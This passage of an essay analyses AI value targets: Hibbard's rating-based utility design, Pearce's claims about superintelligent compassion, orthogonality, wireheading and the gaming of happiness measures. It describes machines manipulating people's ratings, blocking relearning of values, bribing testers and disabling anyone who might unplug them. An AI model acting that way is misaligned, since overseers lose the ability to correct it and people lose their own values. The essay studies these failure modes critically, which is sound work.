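Here z' is one way in which the modelled world might develop, h_d(z') is what *d* goes through in it, and u_d(z') stands for *d*'s values at the end of it. The person giving the rating has therefore already lived through whatever the machine did, including anything it did to her mind. This is the error that Hibbard admitted in his 2012 retraction, because the machine can raise its score by altering her. The corrected version changes one symbol:

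u_d(z_m)(h_d(z')).

The history z_m ends when the first agent makes its model. The future being rated is the same, but the rating now comes from the person as she was at that moment. Nothing the machine does to her afterwards can change the standards it uses to score the result.

Suppose only the novelist's ratings count, and she would rate the finished book at 0.8 whether the machine asks her now or after she has written it. She rates life on the pill at 0.2 now, but would rate it at 1.0 once the pill had altered her.

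| Who rates the future | Finished book | Pill | Machine's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her future self, u_d(z') | 0.8 | 1.0 | Pill |
| Her present self, u_d(z_m) | 0.8 | 0.2 | Book |

The first version closely resembles Parfit's method for choosing between the party and *King Lear*, which compares how glad he would be afterwards in each case. This is a sensible way to choose an evening out because neither evening is designed to make him glad of it. The method becomes dangerous when the chooser can also cause the gladness.

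The table leaves out the two miserable years of writing. Suppose her present self rates each month of writing at 0.1, each month after the book is finished at 0.8, and each month on the pill at 0.2. If the machine discounts by γ = 0.9 a month and ignores her eventual death, the book is worth about 1.6 and the pill 2, so the machine gives her the pill. With γ = 0.99, the book is worth about 65 and the pill 20. Hibbard wants γ close to 1. In his earlier design, far-sightedness made the machine more likely to operate on people's brains, but here it protects projects whose benefits come late.

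### Is this still hedonism?

People can rate a future highly for any reason they like, so a high rating need not mean happiness. Freud could have given a high rating to dying in pain with a clear mind. The contented hermit, whom Hibbard's earlier machine might have given a lower score, can now rate his own life a 1.

The new target is closest to a very broad preference theory. Hibbard says that the ratings may be selfish or altruistic, and he doesn't try to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. Parfit's wish that a stranger should recover would therefore count, even though it has little to do with his own life. This makes the total a poor measure of well-being in the strict sense. The interests of a child with devoted parents and four living grandparents are counted many times, in the ratings of everyone who loves her, while a hermit's may be counted only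 in his own.

Hibbard's own hopes for the future aren't hedonistic either. In the book's last chapter he imagines machines providing better cooking, better jokes, better trashy television and films that people can enter as characters, some of it very addictive. He would rather people used AI to find out why the universe exists, which the preface contrasts with "a hedonistic dead end". But the formula doesn't enforce this hope, because it counts his ratings as only one person's. If most people would give high marks to a life inside addictive films, the formula gives the machine a strong reason to provide one.

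### Can the machine trust the answers?

To get a present person's view of a future, the machine runs two copies of the model. One contains the modelled novelist as she is today, and the other contains a future in which, say, she has taken the pill. The machine connects them so that today's novelist can explore the last short stretch of that future by sight and sound before she rates it. The idea is similar to software Hibbard had helped to write, which let scientists explore weather forecasts in three dimensions. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) compares his approach with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which suggests showing people films of possible lives, and says he prefers an interactive version.

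Hibbard accepts that visualising a life is a less accurate way to judge it than living it, but thinks that people on the whole would still give catastrophes low ratings. That seems right, though most decisions are more like the novelist's. She would see a placid woman who no longer writes, and might rate that life 0.2 partly because she can't feel the woman's contentment. A hedonist could fairly object that the correction preserves her mistakes along with her values. Hibbard knew of no other way to extract values from the model.

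The modelled novelist might also answer differently from the real one. Hibbard compares the machine to someone in a long marriage who can finish their partner's sentences. But couples predict each other well in situations they have often been in together, whereas the machine has to predict how people would rate futures that nobody has seen. Because it searches for the highest ratings, it also tends to pick futures that the model overrates. Suppose real people would give 0.5 to every one of a million possible futures, and the machine's estimates contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about 0.74, although that future is no better than the others. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to smooth out individual inconsistencies, but it won't remove errors that all the modelled people share. They may share many, because they are all parts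 of the same model.

A more serious difficulty is that the tour itself can influence the person taking it. The machine searches for futures that visitors rate highly, and a future could get high ratings by being good to visit. It might have cheerful crowds in the streets and keep the misery out of sight, or have a charming host who persuades visitors that they have misjudged the place. The correction stops the machine from gaining by altering the novelist later, but whatever the future contains can still influence her modelled mind during the tour.

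Hibbard noticed a similar danger elsewhere in the book, where he proposes testing AI designs in a simulated world. He worries that an AI might leave a message there offering its human testers a bribe. His remedy is to finish the simulation before anyone looks at it, so that the testers can't do anything for the AI in return. This wouldn't help with the ratings, because the machine gets a higher number as soon as the modelled visitors are impressed, without needing a favour from them.

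### Children and the dead

Young children can't rate futures, so their modelled parents or guardians do it for them. Real parents and guardians already make short-term decisions for children in roughly this way. But Hibbard wants the machine to plan far ahead, so a five-year-old's modelled parents would also be rating how her middle age might go.

The machine counts only the ratings of people who exist when the first agent makes its model. Otherwise it could raise its score by creating new people who are easy to please. If someone it counts is dead at the time from which it takes the ratings, her rating is 0. Hibbard's 2006 conditions contained a similar rule, for the same reason.

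The rule doesn't apply when a living person rates a future in which she has died. She can rate that future however she likes, so a mother might give 0.9 to one in which she dies saving her child.

### What happens when the machine relearns people's values?

A machine that kept using ratings from a single date would miss later changes in people's values. Hibbard asks whether people today would want their world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He concludes that the machine must regularly relearn people's values, perhaps at every step, and suggests that the people already on its list could decide by consensus whom to add.

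If the machine judges all its plans by today's ratings, it has no reason to alter anyone to get better ratings, but it does have a reason to prevent relearning, because a machine with different ratings would pursue different things. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) analyses this kind of conflict. An agent's existing values affect how willing it is to learn new ones, and may lead it to manipulate the learning process, directly or indirectly. Hibbard's machine might do so indirectly by discouraging anything that tends to change people's values, such as education or travel, since relearning makes no difference if nobody's values change.

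If the machine instead learns to predict the scores it will get after each update, altering people again becomes a way to score higher. Suppose it relearns the novelist's values every month and compares undiscounted totals over five years. Even if she gives every month on the way to the book a generous 0.8, the book's total is 60 × 0.8 = 48. The pill scores 0.2 in the first month and 1.0 in each of the other 59, for a total of 59.2. Her present self's objection lowers the pill's score for only one month, because all the later scores come from the woman it has altered.

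Hibbard recognised both sides of this dilemma. He chose to keep the ratings up to date and add a filter against altering people, an approach he also presents in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*. For each past action, the machine compares two ratings of the events that followed, one from people as they were just before the action and one from people as they were later. If the later rating is higher, the machine treats the difference as a sign that the action made people easier to please, and scores the action 0. It learns from these scores which actions to take. The strictest version of the test allows no increase at any later date, while two looser versions use the average or the trend. Hibbard leaves the choice open. The pill fails the test because it raises the novelist's rating of the same life from 0.2 to 1.0.

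But the filter also blocks some good changes. Piano lessons may raise someone's rating of a musical life from 0.6 to 0.9, which looks just like corruption. Hibbard hoped that the machine would change people's values by giving them better education, but under the strictest test much of that education would score 0. The filter can even override the wishes of people who want their values changed. An addict might give 0.9 to a future in which he is free of his craving, and 1.0 once he gets there. The corrected formula alone would favour treating him, but the filter gives the treatment a 0. In 2019 Hibbard still called it "an interesting question" how present people would rate futures in which their values had changed.

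The filter also misses some bad changes. It assesses everyone's ratings together, so the machine could make some people easier to please if others became harder to please. Deaths also leave room for such changes. Suppose 100 people all rate the course of events at 0.6, then ten die of natural causes and count as 0 from then on. The machine could alter the other 90 until they rated the same events at 0.66, and the average would still be slightly lower than before. So relearning lets the machine's influence on people back in, and the filter blocks only part of it.

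Hibbard felt he had "an ethical obligation" to point out that his proposal is complex. He listed eight parts, including the filter, and said that a proposal this complex probably contains errors. He also thought nobody was likely to prove the proposal ethical, and suggested estimating the probability of failure and making it as small as possible.

### "Collectivist and intrusive"

The machine has to watch a person closely before it can ask a model of that person anything. In his preface, Hibbard calls the design "collectivist and intrusive" and says it goes against his somewhat libertarian instincts. He still proposed it because he thought that under the libertarian alternative, in which people or groups have their own AIs, those AIs would compete with each other and safety rules would be hard to enforce on them. He also expected that companies and police forces would soon be watching people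 about as closely anyway.

He grants that the design is also manipulative, and says that if people give low ratings to overt manipulation, the manipulation will be subtle. The machine is meant to respect people's values, but the ratings allow this because modelled people can mark a future down only for what they notice in it. If the machine quietly arranges for the novelist to meet an editor who talks her into a different ending, her present self, rating that future, will see a finished book and a pleased author.

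Hibbard hoped that openness and consent would make the intrusion acceptable. People would agree to be modelled, and in exchange the machine would take their values into account. He suggested two ways of opting out. Someone could refuse to talk with a surrogate but still let the first agent observe and model her. Her ratings would then count but might be less accurate. Or she could refuse to be modelled at all, and the machine would observe her only incidentally, for instance when she spoke to someone it was watching. Her ratings would not count, so her only protection would be the compassion of the people whose ratings did.

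## What does Pearce think a superintelligence would value?

David Pearce argues that any intelligence complete enough to count as superintelligent would understand what pleasure and pain are like, and would care about them wherever they occurred. Hibbard, by contrast, assumed that a machine wouldn't care about people's well-being unless somebody designed it to. Pearce doesn't propose a goal for engineers to train into a machine, and he thinks that no digital computer could be superintelligent in his sense. He expects the beings with these values to be people's own descendants, with edited genes and computer implants.

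In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) calls this kind of mind a full-spectrum superintelligence. It would have the mathematical and verbal abilities that IQ tests measure. It would also have a self, a unified experience of its surroundings, a sense of what matters, and the ability to take other people's perspectives and explore unfamiliar states of consciousness. Pearce thinks only the mathematical and verbal abilities clearly improve as computers get faster.

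### The argument

His argument has four steps:

1. Experiences are facts about the world. That someone is in pain is as objective a fact as the mass of an electron, and a mind that can't find out about such facts is missing part of reality.
2. Pleasure and pain matter in themselves. Pearce calls the pleasure-pain axis the world's "inbuilt metric" of value, and doubts that "I'm in agony; but the agony doesn't matter" even makes sense.
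3. A full-spectrum superintelligence grasps every subject's experience from the inside, without giving its own a privileged place.
4. It therefore acts to relieve suffering wherever it can. A person whose hand is in a fire pulls it out without first proving that she ought to, and the superintelligence would do the equivalent for everyone.

Pearce's model for this kind of understanding is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a rare condition in which someone who sees another person cut herself feels a stab of pain too. He imagines a mind that responds this way to every creature's experience and is also extremely good at planning. But he qualifies the last step with "perhaps".

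Pearce also warns that even if everyone seeks happiness, it doesn't follow that everyone seeks universal happiness. Genghis Khan presumably wanted to be happy, but he didn't take up everyone's point of view or try to make everyone happy. The argument therefore depends on the superintelligence taking up everyone's point of view, rather than on what all creatures want.

Pearce thinks a superintelligence wouldn't favour humans over other animals. He finds it hard to see why it would want people to carry on as they are, given how they treat other species. He writes that it might turn someone into "a blissful smart angel" but could not wantonly hurt her.

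### Does understanding pain make an agent care?

Pearce needs agony to give everyone who understands it a reason to stop it. This is a stronger claim than that experiences are facts or that agony matters to whoever is in it, both of which are easy to accept. In Pearce and Raal's *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness* (2025), an interview, Pearce considers a critic who says that his suffering may seem bad to him but isn't objectively bad. He replies that if the critic could connect her brain to his, she would feel how bad it was and act accordingly. He adds that nothing is special about his position in the world, so if suffering is bad for him, it is bad for anyone.

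The connected critic would want the pain to stop, but she could stop it for herself by disconnecting the brains. A superintelligence that felt everyone's pain could likewise either help the sufferers or switch off the feeling, and switching it off might be much easier. Pearce could reply that a mind that did this would no longer be full-spectrum, which is true by his definition. But the mind still needs a reason to stay full-spectrum, and wanting to be rid of its own pain doesn't give it one.

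Pearce also moves quickly from the claim that pleasure and pain matter to the claim that nothing else matters in itself. In Parfit's example, Freud felt his pain as bad but still preferred thinking clearly to having it relieved. Someone who fully understood Freud's point of view would understand that preference too, and might leave him in pain.

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, also from 2012, opposes Pearce's conclusion. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Bostrom allowed for some exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. But he didn't rely entirely on Hume. Even if objective moral facts exist, he thought, an agent could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty it takes to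 appreciate them.

Pearce argued about this with Yudkowsky and others on LessWrong in 2013, in the comments on the post *Decision Theory FAQ*. He objected to the post's example of a rational agent, a woman named Jane choosing a hamburger, arguing that her wish for a burger is weaker than the cow's wish not to have its throat cut. He compared her to someone who keeps drinking despite knowing that tomorrow's hangover will outweigh tonight's fun. In both cases, he thought, the weaker preference wins only because it is more vivid. A commenter replied that the hangover frustrates Jane's own aims and the cow's death doesn't. Pearce answered that an ideally rational agent wouldn't give her own present and future selves such special treatment.

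Yudkowsky's example was a machine that always takes the action it expects to produce the most paperclips. If it expects 1,001 paperclips from torturing a factory manager and 1,000 from bribing him, it tortures him. It may know exactly how he will react and why people write essays about the horror of torture, but learning more about his agony changes its choice only if it changes how many paperclips the machine expects from torture or bribery.

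Pearce replied that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it. He thought that discovering conscious experience would be momentous for a machine, and might lead it to revise its goals. Yudkowsky objected that if understanding an experience means being moved by it, Pearce couldn't understand a sentient paperclip maximiser without starting to make paperclips himself. Pearce doubted that paperclips could matter to anyone except through pleasure and pain. But he conceded that if a shortage of paperclips caused the machine superhuman anguish, it could put that anguish ahead of human despair. The concession is consistent with his view, and it means that even a machine with feelings he would recognise might have a good claim to take the metal from people's cars to make paperclips.

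Someone else in the discussion brought up psychopaths, who can be good at reading other people's feelings and use this skill to exploit them. Pearce answered that psychopaths are deluded, because they have an extreme form of everyone's illusion of being at the centre of the world. His distinction between knowing about an experience and knowing what it is like is reasonable, since a blind scientist could predict everything sighted people say about colours and still not know what red looks like. But if not caring about pain automatically counts as not understanding it, no example could show that Pearce is wrong. A torturer who was once tortured himself knows what it is like, and may use that knowledge to choose his methods. Pearce would presumably say that a memory of pain is only a faint copy of it. That is fair, but it would mean that being in pain moves the agent, rather than understanding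 it.

One commenter gave another argument for Pearce's conclusion. A paperclip maximiser can't know in advance which knowledge will be useful, so it may have to find out what pain feels like, and the experience might change its goals. Others replied that the maximiser would foresee this risk and either avoid the experiment or first build a successor whose goals couldn't change.

Armstrong defended a narrower thesis than Bostrom's. He argued that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal are physically possible, and that people who could build a human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong refutes only the extreme view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a few goals. Pearce needn't hold that view. In the LessWrong discussion he suggested treating biological minds, which have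 a pleasure-pain axis, separately from hypothetical paperclip maximisers. He also granted that the orthogonality thesis was plausible for machines if Yudkowsky's picture of self-improving AI was right.

He sounds firmer in Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview for the thirtieth anniversary of his manifesto of that name. He argues there that the objective badness of suffering is a reason to reject the orthogonality thesis. But in the same answer he says that an insentient superintelligence could fill the world with bliss or with misery without knowing what it was doing. So he practically agrees with Bostrom that a digital machine's ability to get things done doesn't bring good values with it, and disagrees with him mainly about minds that can feel.

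### Why Pearce thinks computers feel nothing

Someone watching a red ball roll past sees a single moving object, although different parts of her brain respond to its colour, shape and motion. The binding problem is the question of how the brain produces this unified experience. Pearce suspects that experience is the basic stuff of the physical world, so he isn't very puzzled that a neuron might have a little of it. He is more puzzled by how some of the brain's 86 billion neurons form one mind. In the conversation between Pearce and Raal, he says that 330 million Americans communicate without becoming one mind.

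Pearce thinks digital computers can never combine separate experiences into a single subject. In the interview by Pearce and Joy, he imagines replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer with a speck of experience and running the same program. He argues that the specks would remain separate however fast or complicated the program was, so there would be nobody there to feel pleasure or pain. He says the same is true of large language models and concludes that they have no moral status.

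Pearce thinks brains do better because their neurons briefly share a single quantum state, though he admits that this isn't a mainstream view. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated that the warmth of the brain destroys such states within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, or once every 0.005 seconds, so the gap between two firings is some 50 billion times longer than the state would last. Pearce replies that experience could be a very rapid succession of these states, and that the brain needn't detect them one by one. He proposes testing the idea by looking for quantum interference in nervous tissue.

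His other evidence comes from brain damage. People with motion blindness may see a lion in one place, then another, but never see it move. This shows that binding is useful and depends on the brain, but it doesn't favour quantum physics over more ordinary explanations. Perhaps experience is unified because information about colour, place and motion reaches the same systems for memory, speech and action, and the damage cuts one of the connections.

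That explanation would appeal to functionalists, who think that a system's experiences depend only on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. Suppose surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then do the same with all the others, one at a time. She complains about her toothache just as she did before. If the chips can't support experience, her toothache must have faded away while she went on sincerely complaining about it. Functionalists find this very hard to believe, so they conclude that she is still in pain.

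Pearce accepts that a faithful copy of a brain would be conscious, but denies that classical computer chips could make one, because they would leave out the quantum properties that he thinks produce binding. He grants that an impossibly large classical computer could reproduce a person's behaviour without feeling anything. That behaviour would include talking about experience, which is a difficulty for his argument that people couldn't talk about experience unless it had effects in the brain. He can reply that the computer is physically impossible, so actual talk about experience still comes from actual experience. Language models complicate this reply because they already talk fluently about consciousness, though they learned to do so from human writing.

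If Pearce is right, a caring superintelligence would have to be a biological mind, so nobody can create one by improving today's computers. He expects people to become such minds gradually by rewriting their genes and connecting their brains to unconscious AI. If he is wrong, a computer could contain vast numbers of minds that suffer. He acknowledges in both interviews that this would change his whole project, though he told Raal that he isn't worried about it.

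Pearce has changed his view of what unconscious machines can do. In 2012 he doubted that they would match people at understanding minds, because they would have nothing to understand them with, though he thought it safest to remain agnostic. By 2025 he admitted that the transformer, the design behind current language models, had surprised him. He expected that AI would soon argue for abolishing suffering more convincingly than he could. He still predicted "no zombie putsch or paperclip explosion", using "zombie" to mean a system without experience.

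Pearce's theory of consciousness gives little support to that prediction. A chess program can win without enjoying it. If a machine can persuade people better than Pearce can, it already has much of the social skill that he once thought required a mind, and by his own account it doesn't care what happens to the people it persuades.

### Wireheading, utilitronium and gradients of bliss

A mind that valued only pleasure might sit still and stimulate its own reward system, which is called wireheading. Rats that can stimulate certain areas of their brains by pressing a lever will press it until they collapse. Hungry rats that won't cross an electrified grid for food will cross it for the stimulation. Pearce doubts that wireheads will take over the galaxy, because they don't raise children and, like drug addicts, aren't driven to convert everyone else. A wireheading machine might be more dangerous,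 because if it was maximising its future reward, it would have a reason to disable anyone who might unplug it.

Utilitronium, which Pearce also calls hedonium, is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most bliss per unit of matter and energy. A utilitronium shockwave would spread from some advanced civilisation and convert everything it reached, including planets and people. Classical, hedonist utilitarianism seems to require this, because a person's body and surroundings contain a lot of matter that produces no happiness, and the same matter would produce far more as utilitronium. If happiness counts the same whenever it occurs, a classical utilitarian also cannot put the project off on the grounds that most of the benefit lies far in the future.

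Nobody knows what utilitronium would be like. Pearce wonders whether it would be better to make a few planet-sized minds with sublime experiences or a huge number of tiny specks of bliss. His theory of binding makes the question harder, because specks that never combine into a mind might be worth much less than we would expect from their number.

Pearce wants to raise people's hedonic set-points, the levels of mood they tend to return to, until even their worst moments feel wonderful. His preferred future has neither wireheads nor a shockwave, and people would still feel better or worse as things went well or badly. These "gradients of bliss" would guide them as pleasure and pain do now. In the conversation between Pearce and Raal, he suggests thinking of feelings as running from −10 to 10 today and from 70 to 100 in the future.

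One simple way to get from the old scale to the new one is to multiply each feeling by 1.5 and add 85:

*new feeling* = 1.5 × *old feeling* + 85.

A feeling of −10 becomes 70, and one of 10 becomes 100. If a novelist's bad day of writing used to feel like −6 and finishing a chapter like 8, they now feel like 76 and 97. She still has a reason to finish the chapter. As with decision utility, changing the zero and the unit doesn't change her choices among such options. For a hedonist, though, the new scale is an enormous improvement, because her bad days are no longer below zero. Unlike the pill, it needn't take away her wish to write the book. It could change some other choices, such as how long she wants to live, because every extra day would now be worth at least 70.

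This is a more attractive picture than permanent, uniform ecstasy, and Pearce thinks people with very different moral views could support it. Whether raising everyone's set-point would respect their choices is a separate question. There is some reason to think it is biologically possible, since a few people already have very high set-points. In his interview with Joy, Pearce mentions Jo Cameron and says researchers should study people like her for pitfalls as well as benefits. But her mood is only modestly above other people's compared with a range that starts at 70, so her case doesn't show that a whole range of feelings could be raised that far and still guide people properly.

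Pearce's goal of making suffering physically impossible and eventually inconceivable also creates a problem for his main argument. Descendants who couldn't conceive of agony wouldn't know what it feels like, so by his own standard they would lack the understanding that is supposed to make a superintelligence care. If they met suffering creatures on another planet, they would have to rely on principles or second-hand knowledge. They could restore their capacity for pain to understand the creatures, but that would create more suffering.

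### Negative utilitarianism and the off-switch

Pearce describes himself as a lexical negative utilitarian, not a classical one. He puts reducing suffering ahead of any amount of happiness, and uses happiness only to break ties. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

His favourite illustration is Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on the torment of one child in a basement. Suppose a million citizens each have a happiness of 10 and the child has −10. These numbers and the others below are invented.

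| World | Happiness minus suffering | Suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Omelas | 9,999,990 | 10 |
| No life at all | 0 | 0 |
| A million people on gradients of bliss | 85,000,000 | 0 |
| Utilitronium | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0 |

Classical utilitarianism ranks Omelas far above a lifeless world, and lexical negative utilitarianism ranks it below. Both rank utilitronium first. This is surprising for negative utilitarianism, because Pearce told Joy that it doesn't oblige a superintelligence to launch a shockwave. He thinks people have no further duties once they have abolished suffering, so more happiness would be better but optional. But a machine that simply picked the highest-ranked outcome would use happiness to choose between outcomes without suffering, and would therefore pick utilitronium.

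Pearce also has a reason to want happiness. He counts boredom, disappointment and the faintest regret that life isn't better as suffering, so making life superb is a way to get rid of them. He also suggests a compromise with classical utilitarians, in which a civilisation living on gradients of bliss would survive in a small region surrounded by utilitronium. If that civilisation kept a billionth of the available matter, the compromise would sacrifice at most about a billionth of the possible bliss, though a strict maximiser would still object to losing it.

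The pleasure-pain axis doesn't support Pearce's priority for suffering. If agony reveals its own badness, then bliss would seem to reveal its own goodness, and in his discussion with Raal he calls this "a critical challenge for negative utilitarianism". He replies by imagining a genie who offers him an enormous increase in pleasure in exchange for a smaller but still terrible increase in someone else's suffering. A classical utilitarian has to accept, which Pearce finds obscene. Many people would agree with him, but this appeal to moral intuition doesn't show that a mind with access to everyone's feelings, including those of the person who gains the pleasure, would refuse the offer. In 2012 he had left open the possibility that superintelligences would end up doing what classical utilitarianism requires.

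Negative utilitarianism is notorious for seeming to imply that we ought to end all life painlessly, since that is the quickest way to end all suffering. Pearce told Raal that he would press a hypothetical off-switch for all suffering. He also said he would choose a utilitronium shockwave over a lifeless universe, as the tiebreak would suggest.

Pearce's objections to destroying the world are mostly practical. No switch that would do it exists, and he thinks talking about one drives away people who would otherwise help to reduce suffering. He wants the law to protect the sanctity of life, on negative utilitarian grounds, because people suffer if they don't feel safe. He uses the same reasoning about a blissful civilisation that faces a single future pinprick. Painlessly destroying it would prevent the pinprick, but the fear of being destroyed would be far worse, so he would allow the pinprick.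 He admits that this argument needs more work. It counts against a public policy of destroying civilisations, because people would dread it, but not against someone pressing a button once, in secret.

In 2012 Pearce warned that idealists are more likely than misanthropes to wipe out humanity, and that compassionate negative utilitarians with the right technical skills might try. He also argued that humanity has to survive if anyone is to help suffering creatures elsewhere in the universe. That argument gives a negative utilitarian a reason to keep people alive, but only while their descendants seem likely to prevent more suffering than they cause.

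A powerful AI that pursued Pearce's ethics literally would be especially dangerous, because it might be able to build the switch that he says doesn't exist. In the interview by Pearce and Joy, he says that if Yudkowsky is right and AI soon kills everyone, it will have done what traditional negative utilitarianism recommends. "Sadly, I think Eliezer is wrong," he adds, and predicts hundreds more years of misery.

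## Can happiness be measured well enough to be a target?

Researchers measure happiness by asking people how they feel right now, how an experience was, or how satisfied they are with life as a whole. They also study faces and brains, and train models to predict what people would report. Many of these measures are good enough to compare two medical procedures or track a country's mood over the years. A target for a powerful machine has to meet a higher standard, because the machine will search for every way to raise the number, including ways that leave people no happier.

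### Pain as felt and pain as remembered

The most direct way to measure happiness is to ask people repeatedly how they feel. In the 1990s Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman studied 154 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The patients reported their pain every 60 seconds and later rated the procedure as a whole. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average examination lasted 23 minutes, with a standard deviation of 13, so some patients were in discomfort for far longer than others. Yet the length of the examination was barely related to the overall rating. The correlation was 0.03, where 0 means that length doesn't help predict the rating and 1 means that it predicts the rating perfectly. The average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments had a correlation of 0.67 with the overall rating. Psychologists call the first finding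 duration neglect and the second the peak-end rule.

People's choices can follow the same pattern. In *When More Pain is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman et al. (1993) had volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for a minute. In another trial, the volunteers did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt, but less. Most chose the longer trial when they had to repeat one of the two.

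The 682-patient trial mentioned earlier, in which doctors prolonged half of the examinations, was an attempt to put this to medical use. Near the end of each examination, the doctor opened a sealed envelope to find out whether to prolong it, and didn't tell the patient (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003, *Memories of colonoscopy*).

| | Usual procedure | Extended procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
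| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Came back for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The improvement in memory is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in return rates could easily be. Redelmeier and colleagues got a clearer result only after adjusting for the patients' history, the reason for the examination and what the doctors found. They then estimated that the extended procedure raised the odds of returning by 41%, but the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 96%.

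Minimising pain as people feel it can conflict with minimising pain as they remember it. Suppose an examination has nine minutes of pain at level 4 and a last minute at level 8. The total, which measures felt pain, is 44, and the average of the peak and the end, which stands for remembered pain, is 8. Five more minutes at level 2 would raise the total to 54 but lower the peak-end average to 5. A machine that minimises felt pain would therefore stop after ten minutes, while one that minimises remembered pain would continue. Better painkillers would reduce both kinds of pain, but if some pain remains, the designers have to decide whether the machine should serve the person having the experience or the person looking back on it.

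Memory is the easier of the two to exploit. Nearly nine in ten patients in the trial received midazolam, a sedative that also interferes with forming memories. A machine designed to minimize only remembered pain could give more midazolam and skip the painkillers, which would leave the patient in the same position as the amnesiac with the two toasters. If it were designed to maximize remembered pleasure, it could provide a few intense moments and a good ending, and neglect the rest.

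It might also have a reason to keep people uninformed. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, points out that the trick may stop working on patients who know about it, though nobody has tested this. He thinks doctors who secretly prolong pain are being paternalistic, and that they can't call it a nudge, because a patient who doesn't know about the extra minutes can't refuse them.

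Later research suggests that memory is somewhat more reliable than these examples imply. In the 2003 trial, average pain over the whole examination predicted remembered discomfort better (0.56) than the worst moment (0.44) or the last three minutes (0.33). Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All’s well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found that the correlation for peak and end together was 0.58, about the same as for the plain average. Length again had practically no effect. The peak-end rule may hardly apply to whole days. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), research in three countries found that the best predictor of how people rated a day was their average feeling, weighted by how long each part lasted, and that they largely ignored how the day ended.

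Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, looked at a longer period. Their 1,889 participants, in Germany and Poland, answered short surveys by phone or email several times a day for four weeks, giving 131,575 reports. At the end, the participants judged their well-being. Peaks and ends influenced these judgements more than they should have, but how much depended on the wording of the question and on whether the researchers defined a peak as a moment, a day or a week. In studies of this kind, average momentary reports and later judgements typically correlate at between 0.4 and 0.8. That is close enough for psychologists to use one as a rough substitute for the other, but the two could differ much more if a machine strongly optimised for either.

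In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) favoured measuring happiness moment by moment, by frequently recording how good or bad people feel and adding up the results over time, so that an hour counts for more than a minute. This avoids duration neglect, but it is just as open to manipulation. In the larger of the two international samples that Scharbert and colleagues used, surveys arrived at random times between 9 am and 6 pm. A machine scored on those surveys could move everything unpleasant to the evening. It could also keep people too busy to answer when they felt bad, and the average participant in that sample already completed only about 66 of roughly 112 surveys. More frequent surveys would help with both problems, but they wouldn't stop the machine from being nicer to people who give cheerful answers.

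Kahneman lost confidence in the project. In 2018 he told an interviewer that people don't seem to want to be happy in his sense, and would rather be satisfied with their lives.

### Is one person's 7 another person's 7?

Surveys of life satisfaction usually ask for a single number, often from 0 to 10, and people may use the scale differently. One woman might reserve 10 for her wedding day and call an excellent year a 7, while her sister says 10 whenever nothing is wrong. If the sisters are equally satisfied, a machine that helps whoever has the lower score will favor the first sister even though she is no less satisfied than the second.

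Some evidence suggests that people share a scale, at least for pain. In the earlier colonoscopy research, an observer estimated the pain of 53 patients every minute without asking them. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings, and doctors' overall ratings correlated with the patients' at 0.67. These correlations would have been much lower if each patient had used the numbers in their own way.

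But a correlation depends only on whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. If every doctor rated every patient's pain exactly three points too low, the correlation would be unaffected. *Clinician-reported Gloucester Comfort Scale scores underestimate patient discomfort and pain during colonoscopy* (2025) compared clinicians' ratings with patients' own at two Dutch centres and found a similar error, with clinicians often rating the pain too low.

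Satisfaction scores also predict what people do. The economists Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported in 2022, using decades of surveys from Germany, Britain and Australia, that people are more likely to leave jobs, homes or partners they rate low, and that the chance of leaving falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. This is good evidence that the numbers aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that going from 3 to 4 improves someone's life as much as going from 8 to 9, since leaving a job also depends on having an alternative.

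The size of the steps between answers can decide which of two policies is better. Suppose that under one policy half of a town's people answer 5 and half answer 9, and under another everyone answers 6. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6. Now suppose that the true levels of happiness behind the answers 5, 6 and 9 are 1, 6 and 9. The first policy's true average is then only 5, so the second is better, even though people's answers are the same and still rank the three states correctly. The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued in 2019 that stretching the scale in this way can reverse several well-known findings about average happiness, although some of the stretches they needed were quite extreme.

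Researchers can correct for some differences in how people use numbers by asking everyone to rate the same thing, such as the life of a described person or the darkness of a grey circle. If one sister rates the described person's life 8 and the other rates it 6, researchers can adjust each sister's rating of her own life accordingly. This adjustment assumes that the sisters imagine the same person, and that each is as strict with herself as with a stranger.

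The correction helps only a little against a strong optimiser. Without it, the optimiser could raise everyone's score by showing people films of miserable lives before each survey, so that their own lives looked good by comparison. With it, researchers would notice, because the films would also raise people's ratings of the person in the description. The optimiser would then need a method that raised only people's ratings of themselves, and flattery might work.

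### Faces and voices

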